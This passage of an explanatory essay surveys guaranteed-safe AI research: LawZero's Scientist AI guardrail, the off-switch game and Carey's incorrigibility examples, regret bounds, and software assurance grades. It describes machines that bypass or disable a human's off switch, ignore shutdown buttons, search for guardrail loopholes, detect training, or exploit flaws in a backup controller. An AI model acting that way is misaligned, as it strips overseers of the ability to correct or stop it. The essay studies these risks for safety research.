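| From the true hidden list | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
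| Average over all theories | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| Cautious maximum | Few explosions and little reward with α near 0, frequent explosions with α near 1 |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the cautious maximum with a low α |

Even the guardrail with access to the hidden list failed at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10 per cent risk per turn compounds to 93 per cent over 25 turns.

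With α in the middle of its range, the cautious maximum performed much like the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, because every theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 1/20,000, but with α near 0 the guardrail forbade almost every lever. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious maximum to a plain average, even in a game where the true theory is certain to be on the list.

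### Why a neural network turns the bound into an estimate

Nobody can calculate exact weights for all theories of the real world, so Bengio plans to train a neural network to estimate them. Suppose the network gives the three heater theories weights of 0.73, 0.26 and 0.01. The average risk is then about 0.007 instead of 0.0232, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.02 allows an action it should have blocked. The theorems are still true, but they apply to the exact weights, not to the network's estimates.

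If an engineer could prove that the estimated risk is never off by more than 0.02, adding this margin to the estimate would give a sound bound again, of about 0.027. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes margins of this kind but leaves their required size to future work.

They rely instead on convergence, the claim that the network's estimates approach the exact values as training continues. As with the repeated simulations of the heater, we still don't know how large the error is today, and it may even grow for a while before it shrinks.

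In the 2026 paper, convergence is an assumption rather than a theorem. The assumption is only that the share of questions with large errors shrinks towards zero, so a few bad answers may remain at any given time. An agent looking for loopholes in the guardrail would search for those questions. More computation also only brings the network closer to the best conclusion from its data. If the data contains no sign that heaters can fail, even the exact weights will be misleading.

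### LawZero's safety case

LawZero started in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported its funding as $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported $40 million. Bengio has become more optimistic since then. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) quotes him (in translation) as "very convinced" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

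The 2026 paper is LawZero's formal argument for this. It addresses the worry that a network trained to predict might learn to pursue goals of its own, for example by imitating the people whose writing it learns from. The design has three parts:

- **Training data.** Software labels most text as something a person said. "The heater is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that the heater is safe", and the network must estimate separately whether the claim is true.
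- **Training.** The network's score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people read its answers. The paper calls this consequence invariance.
- **Use.** Separate code, which people can audit, compares the risk of harm if it releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the code withholds it.

Training is partly random, so it could produce many different networks. Bengio and colleagues sort these into bands by how far their answers are from the exact ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Their main theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous network is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

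The proof takes a few lines, but it is difficult to show that C and R are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice. For C, it argues that nothing in training favours dangerous networks, because training never rewards consequences. For R, it gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to make 100 mistakes with each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 network in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all of them.

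The tiny number depends on the mistakes being independent, which is doubtful here, although the theorem itself doesn't require independence. For example, a network might always give the same probability of harm whether the chatbot's reply is released or withheld. The guardrail would then never detect any added risk and would accept every reply, so a single fault would cause all 10,000 mistakes. Training should move the network away from such answers, but R is the worst share in any band, including bands that the network leaves during training. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous networks could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with common kinds of error.

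LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Nobody has yet shown that any real system meets these conditions. The paper lists requirements for the software that labels the data but gives no finished algorithm, and leaves most of the testing to future work. It also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

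Most of LawZero's published results are theoretical. In one experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is being trained, since developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training. The experiment provides useful evidence about the problem but doesn't test Bengio's solution.

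### Can a system that only answers questions do harm?

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) raised an objection to AI systems that only answer questions. Such a system still affects the world through its answers, and a skilful one might persuade people to give it more control. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network needs an incentive to do this, and that their training never provides one.

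Their reply doesn't resolve the problem of forecasts that come true because people believe them. If the system publishes a 90 per cent probability that a bank will fail this week, customers withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it publishes 5 per cent, they leave their money there and the bank probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't settle which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the auditable code, which could pick the safer forecast. That is better than leaving it to a neural network, but someone must then write down which outcomes are safer.

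Another objection starts from Bengio's claim that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all. One possible answer is that judging a plan can be easier than inventing it, so the two systems might need different skills. Judging is easier for a mathematical proof, but often not for a new chemical, which may take a day to design and years to test. The paper also argues that no filter can reliably block every harmful prompt, and that sometimes nobody can judge an action without carrying it out. A guardrail can still refuse whenever it is uncertain, but this makes the agent less useful.

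*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and operational controls. This role is more realistic at present because the other layers could catch some of the network's errors.

### Grades for Scientist AI

| System | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with ten levers | W3 | S3 | V9 if α is low enough for the theorem |
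| Scientist AI with exact weights | W2 | S2 | V9 under the same condition, but nobody can compute the weights |
| Scientist AI with a neural network | W2 | S2 | V6 at most, if someone proves that it converges |

Scientist AI fits W2 closely, since it learns many causal theories and gives each a probability. It would reach W4 only if someone also proved that these theories follow soundly from physical law.

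The specification is at S2 because people describe harm in ordinary language and a neural network interprets it. The network can consider several interpretations at once, which gives some protection against a single misreading. A formal definition of harm, drafted by AI and audited by people, would raise the specification to S5.

A Scientist AI that provably converged would have an asymptotic guarantee. This meets Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of GS AI but falls below V8, their minimum for a strong guarantee.

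## Provably beneficial AI: theorems about idealised agents

Bengio wants an AI system without goals. Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, but which is uncertain what those preferences are and must infer them from people's behaviour. Russell and his colleagues have proved theorems about how such a machine would behave. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, works on theorems about machines that learn.

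The heater proof was about one particular controller. We can also prove facts about the best solution to a problem, such as keeping a room comfortable at the lowest cost, before anyone has a program that finds that solution. For example, if comfort counts only while someone is in the room, and the heat never lasts until the next visit, the best solution never heats an empty room. An engineer who trains a neural network to run the heater then knows what to aim for, but not whether the network achieves it.

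### Assistance games

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible rewards and updates them as it watches the human. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that in the best solutions, the human actively teaches and the machine actively learns, because neither can score well alone. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest "provably beneficial to the human" as a natural specification.

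*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind this design. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch.

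Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the machine doesn't.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the machine thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. The machine learns about the action's value from the human's decision, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off.

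Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This is positive until e reaches about 0.43, above which the machine does better to switch itself off.

A more confident machine has less reason to defer. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once yields 8.5 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5e. The machine therefore acts without asking once e exceeds about 0.095. The theorem still holds, but the human keeps control only if the machine is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough, and the theorem doesn't establish either condition.

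Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 2 per cent of the time. At odds of 0.95 and 0.05, deferring to the human yields about 8.35, which is less than the 8.5 from bypassing them. The machine therefore bypasses a human who would have stopped the bad action 98 per cent of the time, because unnecessary stops would lose slightly more value on average than correct stops would save.

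This is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the same calculation allows a machine to overrule a competent adult whose error rate it overestimates.

Designers could make the machine defer more often by making it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the value the machine can produce, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their game has only one decision, and the human's choice is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

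### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the machine's designers set them to 0.95 and 0.05. The human errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth −2 and deferring 4.6. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the machine starts with the correct probabilities.

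*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of examples built around such errors. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In Carey's examples, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates +54 instead of −50.

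A machine with this error always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives a positive expected result. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the machine may ignore it, since it calculates that carrying on is worth more than stopping.

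Carey then tried several repairs:

- **A hard-coded button.** If the machine must obey the button, the human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the machine does something else. The expected result rises to 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works, the loss returns.
- **A reward for shutting down.** A large reward makes even a correctly programmed machine shut itself down, so it produces nothing.
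- **Exact compensation.** The machine receives as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button costs something, but fails if the machine can gain even slightly by avoiding it, for example by reusing the button's parts.

One reply is to test the machine's assumptions before trusting it. Smitha Milli and her co-authors proposed that the machine obey the human for a trial period and check whether its model predicts the human's choices. If the predictions are poor, it continues to obey permanently. This would expose many errors, but Carey describes a machine whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, so the human appears to have only one option. The machine's predictions therefore seem perfect during the trial, and afterwards it performs the bad action forever.

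Another reply is to give the machine a prior broad enough to cover every mistake its designers might have made. Carey answers that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and that any approximation could contain errors. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when the design is flawed.

Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work despite large errors elsewhere in the system. Verifying the module's code should be feasible, since engineers have already verified several thousand lines of code in seL4. But the rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and proving that would again require knowledge of the whole system.

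Even an error-free machine may be unable to learn the human's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that one choice can't reveal a goal with certainty if the same choice would also serve another goal. Suppose the human wants either warmth, which only the heater provides, or dry air, which the heater and a fan both provide. Each goal starts with a probability of 1/2, and someone who wants dry air is equally likely to pick either device. If the human turns on the heater, the probability of warmth rises only to 2/3. If both goals always led to the same choices, the machine could never tell them apart by watching. The paper's solution relies on people choosing actions partly to teach the machine, and on the machine interpreting those actions that way. That may help with a cooperative user, but it adds another assumption about how people behave.

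### Regret bounds and the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents that learn and plan. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that a proof reduces the alignment problem to becoming confident in the proof's assumptions. She compares such a proof to a proof that a protocol is secure, which can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

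She starts from AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Much as Scientist AI weights theories, AIXI gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and a plan that is best on average over many environments may still do badly in the agent's actual environment.

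A regret bound addresses the second problem. Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. A bound over a class of environments limits the regret in every one of them, rather than on average.

Most such bounds assume that the real environment is in the class, much as Bengio's theorems assume that the true theory is on the list. Kosoy considers this unrealistic because the world is far more complex than any agent in it and contains other agents. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) therefore uses models that assign a set of probability distributions to each action. As in the heater's world model, the sets express nondeterminism. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set each time, and can even depend on what the learner has done before. One of the paper's examples is a household robot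 that can predict how objects move but can only narrow down what people might do.

Suppose a learner chooses one of two heating programmes each day, and its reward is the fraction of the day when the room is comfortable. According to one model, programme A guarantees 0.7 a day and programme B guarantees 0.5. The best guaranteed total over 100 days is therefore 70. If the learner collects only 64 on average in the worst environment the model allows, its regret is 6. If another model is also true and programme B guarantees 0.8 a day under it, a learner with low regret for every model must also collect a total close to 80.

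Appel and Kosoy proved a bound for tasks divided into episodes, each of which starts afresh. If an episode has H steps, with S possible situations and A actions, some algorithm has a regret over T episodes of roughly

H × √(S³ × A × T),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. They scale the rewards so that the best guaranteed value is at most 1 per episode. Since the total regret grows only with the square root of T, 100 times as many episodes reduce the average regret per episode to a tenth. The best earlier bound would have reduced it only to about a fifth.

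With 20 steps, 10 situations and 4 actions, the bound is about 1,265 × √T. Regret over T episodes can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is uninformative until about 1.6 million episodes. A real house has far more than 10 possible situations, which would raise that number further.

For a finite list of models, the prediction method works like a betting market. Each model bets against the market's current forecast, and a true model reliably makes money when the forecast contradicts it. The algorithm chooses forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. A true model therefore can't keep winning, which limits how long the forecasts can stay wrong. With 1,000 models and 95 per cent confidence, the total squared error against any true model stays below about 10.6 over any number of rounds. A separate, pessimistic bettor makes money if the forecasts promise more reward than the learner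 gets.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this question for bandits, which are simpler problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses among the same options.

### Mistakes that no one can undo

An agent with low regret can still cause a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, a regret of √T is 1,000, which could consist of 1,000 rounds with the worst possible outcome, and the bound doesn't rule out a catastrophe in any of them.

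Irreversible mistakes also make ordinary regret bounds impossible. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a bad state and action B to a good one, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and can't recover from a wrong guess. Appel and Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each episode starts afresh, which doesn't hold for irreversible mistakes in the real world.

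Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can consult a human mentor. They score the learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so later successes can't offset one disaster. In general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero over time.

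*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to a learner that must also earn rewards. The learner mostly follows an ordinary algorithm but asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof assumes local generalisation, roughly that what the learner learns in one situation applies to similar ones. This kind of theorem is more useful for safety than a plain regret bound, but the guarantee can fail when two situations look similar and only one is dangerous. It also depends on the mentor, as the off-switch game depends on the human.

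### What a trained system would need

To apply the off-switch theorem to a trained system, someone would have to show that the network's choices are close enough to the ideal solution. How close they must be depends on how much better deferring is than the next best option. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 8.98 and acting 8.5. A network that could misjudge each value by 0.25 might therefore act when it should defer. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, deferring is better by 5.3, so errors of that size wouldn't matter. Engineers would also need evidence that the network's beliefs about human preferences and human mistakes are accurate.

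To apply a regret bound to a trained system, researchers would have to show that the system learns at least as well as the algorithm in the theorem and that its environment fits one of the theorem's models. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already come close to the kind of efficient general-purpose learning her agenda seeks, so a theory of deep learning could help connect the theorem to trained systems. She doesn't prioritise developing such a theory, partly because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

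The UK AI Security Institute has made this link a separate research area. Its *Learning Theory* aims to explain how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. It notes that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when the inputs change or an attacker chooses the worst possible prompt. A regret bound for an idealised learner doesn't rule out such failures.

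Researchers have also begun to build small agents directly from the theory. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's framework for reasoning with sets of probabilities. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of the framework as a learning agent. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case value, and in their experiments it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners.

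Their agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent took only the closed box, which is more profitable when the predictor is accurate. The problem tests whether an agent can handle an environment that responds to its policy, as people often do. But the implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it couldn't run even the heater.

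### Grades for theorems about ideal agents

| Object | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch theorem | W3 | S3 in the example, S7 as the aim | V10 for the theorem |
| Appel and Kosoy's regret bound | W3 | S3 | V9 for the theorem |
| Aryal and colleagues' agent | W3 | S3 | V1, from experiments |
| Large trained system based on either theory | W1 if it learns its own model of people | No clear level | Below V8 without further proof |

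The theorems reach W3, like the other results about hand-written models. The regret bound looks a little like W5, since it covers a whole class of environments, but Kosoy's two-environment example shows that no regret bound can hold in every possible world.

An assistance game doesn't fit well anywhere on the S scale. The game represents everything the human wants as a single unknown quantity, so in principle it could cover S7. But nobody has written down what that quantity contains, and a machine that learns it may store it in a network that people can't read.

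The V scale fits worst. A verifier is supposed to check a particular policy, but the off-switch theorem describes the optimal policy, which by definition maximises the human's expected reward. The proof is short enough for people to follow, so it deserves V10 as mathematics, but a company that trained a machine to play the game could claim no more than V5 until it verified that machine.

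## Assurance grades in computer security and industrial safety

The W, S and V levels date from 2024, but buyers of secure computers and safety equipment have relied on assurance grades for decades. In both fields, one document specifies what a product must do, and a separate grade indicates the strength of the evidence that it does.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile lists the requirements for a type of product, such as an operating system or a smart card. A security target lists the maker's claims about one product, and may take its requirements from a profile. An independent laboratory checks these claims at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

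For the heater controller, the rule "never above 50 degrees" would go into the profile. The level would depend on whether the evaluators only tested the controller or also studied its design and code.

In the current definitions, set out in Common Criteria (2022), higher levels require more evidence and resistance to stronger attackers:

| Level | Main evidence added at this level | Attackers the product must resist |
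|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | User documentation and independent tests | Those using publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Basic design and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Description of the architecture, broader tests, controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and a sample of the code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | All the security code and a semi-formal design | Moderate |
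| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formal high-level design and independent confirmation of every test | High |

EAL4 is the highest level that a company can probably afford for a product it has already built. EAL7 is practical only for products with a few narrowly defined security functions. The seL4 team proved that seL4's code matches its formal design, which even EAL7 doesn't require.

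The levels measure how thoroughly evaluators checked the claims, whatever the claims are. India's Common Criteria certification scheme warns that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better security.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, and promoted it heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluators had checked Windows against NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), with some additions. The US National Security Agency had derived this profile from requirements published in 1985. It made several assumptions about where people would use the product:

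- Users cooperate, and any attempts to breach security are accidental or casual.
- Administrators are competent and are neither careless nor hostile.
- Every other computer that the system communicates with has the same management and follows the same security policy.

The last assumption is false for any computer on the internet. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, an often-cited criticism by Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, translates the profile into advice that users stay off the internet, avoid email, and install nothing unless they trust its developer completely. Shapiro was developing a rival operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

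He argued that a level means nothing without the profile. For example, a customer may need a program that always paints the screen black, while a supplier has an EAL4 certificate for one that very reliably paints it red. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems was available, and that commercial Unix and Linux systems were no better.

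The text of the profile supports Shapiro, since NSA wrote in it that the profile was not meant to protect against determined and well-funded attackers. In the terms of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the claim that users cooperate is part of the world model, and the rules about who may read a file are part of the specification. The Common Criteria put both in the profile, so a buyer who looks only at the assurance level learns nothing about either.

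Shapiro's criticism of EAL4 itself, that evaluators need not examine the software at all, is weaker. Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that evaluators must inspect a sample of the code and continue until they are confident in the security functions. The current definition of EAL4 also requires a sample. But a sample can miss a fault, and at the time EAL4 covered only attackers with low "attack potential", the standard's measure of skill and resources.

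Jarvis also defended the scheme as a whole. He argued that nobody had claimed the profile was enough for a computer on the internet, and that the security target listed for buyers exactly what the evaluators had checked. He did not blame the framework if people compared products by level alone. His defense of the standard is fair, but few buyers have the expertise to read a security target. The US government had also begun to require evaluations for products that handle national security information, which gave companies a reason to choose a profile they could already meet.

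Level and content are also less separate than they look. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), a message to a cryptography mailing list, points out that the instructions for evaluating a login system are so precise that a product can hardly pass without the right functions. Shapiro also doubted that the profile could support any level above EAL3, but warned that he might have misunderstood. The NSA chose EAL3 for the profile as the level suited to a moderate risk, which reads more like a minimum than a maximum.

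### How the schemes work now

The American scheme has largely replaced the levels with protection profiles. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* notes the switch, and a vendor's guide, Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, dates it to 2013. A product must now conform exactly to a profile written for its type of technology. NIAP (2023), which runs the scheme, argues that this makes evaluations faster, cheaper and more predictable.

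A profile can still leave out what matters most. According to the evaluation company atsec, NIAP added a rule in February 2025 that the profile must cover the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". This rule would prevent a product from being certified for a minor feature alone. It would still have allowed the Windows profile, which covered an operating system's main security functions but assumed harmless users.

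The European Union has kept general grades but reduced them to two, "substantial" and "high". Viou (2026) explains that the grade depends on how deeply evaluators searched for vulnerabilities. The standard has five depths of search, and the lower two count as substantial and the upper three as high. EAL4 includes the third depth, so a product that resists only attackers slightly above the basic level can be graded "high". Shapiro had already complained of "grade inflation" in 2002, because he thought the word "moderate" made an evaluation sound stronger than it was.

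Countries also limit how far they trust one another's certificates. The international agreement of 2014 covers levels only up to EAL2, unless the countries have developed the profile together, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The seven levels remain in the standard's latest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

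### Safety integrity levels

Industrial safety engineers attach numbers to their grades. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Engineers first define a safety function, such as "cut the heater's power when the room reaches 49 degrees". They then choose one of four safety integrity levels (SIL), which set how often the function may fail:

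| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously | Failures per demand, if people rarely need the function |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose the ordinary controller would overheat the room about once a year, and the owners will accept one overheating in 5,000 years. The cut-off may then fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, so it needs SIL 3.

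The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the danger, but meeting it doesn't show that the safety function is the right one. For example, a cut-off that reliably switches the heater off at 49 degrees can have SIL 4 in a building where the real danger is frozen pipes.

Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from records of how relays wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 61508 therefore mainly recommends software development methods for each level, including formal methods for the highest. Following these methods is good practice, but it doesn't show that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours.

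### A billion hours of testing

Testing could in principle supply the missing number, but for life-critical software it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With one copy on test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear on average. With ten copies it would take 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years.

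SIL 4 is slightly less demanding. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, engineers would need to run it for about 300 million hours without one, or 34,000 years on one machine. A company that ran 100,000 copies of an AI system could collect those hours in about four months, but only after putting the system into use.

Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six stages of repair. The flight-control system handles 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 in a flight, so it must fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. If the program kept improving at the same pace, the programmers would reach this rate after fixing 23 faults. Finding the 23rd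 would take about 340,000 years, because that fault would hardly ever cause a failure.

Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception to this calculation if engineers can test them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing to meet the same requirement, and one that receives one input a day needs 16 months. A gatekeeper that approves one plan a day would take much longer to test if the plans are complicated, because someone must also judge whether each answer was right, which would take far longer than a tenth of a second.

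Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If we start with no idea of a program's failure rate and it then runs for a year without failing, the chance that it will run for another year without failing is only about one half. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

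### The probability that software is perfect

A proof covers every execution, so it doesn't naturally lead to a failure rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) instead considers the probability that a simple and thoroughly analysed program is perfect, meaning that it never fails in operation.

In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby distinguishes perfection from correctness, because a program can be correct relative to a flawed specification. Someone must decide which claims in the system's safety argument are critical, and a perfect program satisfies those claims. The probability of perfection must therefore allow for mistakes in the specification and the world model as well as in the proof. The missing check in seL4's cache operations would count against perfection, although the theorem was correct.

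This measure is especially useful over long periods. A program that fails on average once per million hours has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a million hours. If a program has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, its chance of ever failing is at most 1 per cent.

For most purposes, 1 per cent is still too high, so Littlewood and Rushby combine the program with a second system. Suppose the heater has two independent ways to switch off. Channel A is a complicated controller that fails to switch the heater off on 1 demand in 1,000. Channel B is a small verified cut-off with a 2 per cent chance of being imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.

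We can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels, because a difficult demand may defeat both, as fog does with a camera and a laser scanner. The argument for a possibly perfect channel avoids this problem:

1. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, which doesn't change from one demand to the next.
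3. If we know A's true failure rate, learning whether B is perfect therefore tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen demand.
4. So the two probabilities can be multiplied, and the system fails on at most 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 of demands.

This result falls within SIL 4. Engineers could establish A's failure rate with about 3,000 successful tests, but testing the whole system directly to the same standard would take about 150,000.

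The theorem applies only if each channel can make the system safe on its own, which is true of a heater but not of an aircraft in flight. B must also be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also stress in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the bound holds only in such special cases.

The multiplication also requires the true values of both probabilities, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that engineers misunderstood the heater. If they did, A fails on 1 demand in 100 and B is imperfect with probability 0.5. If they didn't, the figures are 1 in 10,000 and 0.01. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.00006. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then average the results, which gives about 0.0005, almost eight times as much. The first figure is too low because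 the same misunderstanding makes both a failure of A and an imperfection in B more likely.

Estimating B's probability of perfection is largely a matter of judgement. Testers and users found faults in seL4, CompCert and verified distributed systems, so a figure of 98 per cent would be hard to defend for software of that size. It would be easier to justify for a cut-off with a few dozen lines of code.

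Safeguarded AI's backup controllers resemble channel B, with an unverified AI system as channel A. But an AI system that discovered a flaw in B might deliberately trigger it. The AI system's failure rate in earlier tests would then be a poor guide, and the small product would understate the risk.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. It recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, and it treats coverage separately from the level of assurance, much as the Common Criteria separate a security target from its EAL.

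Auditors could establish very thoroughly that a company follows its own policy on dangerous capabilities, even if the policy allows far too much. Anyone who publishes an assurance level should therefore name the standard the auditors applied. Shapiro did this for Windows 2000 by writing its grade as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials before the level.

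## Ranking the agendas without fixing the specification

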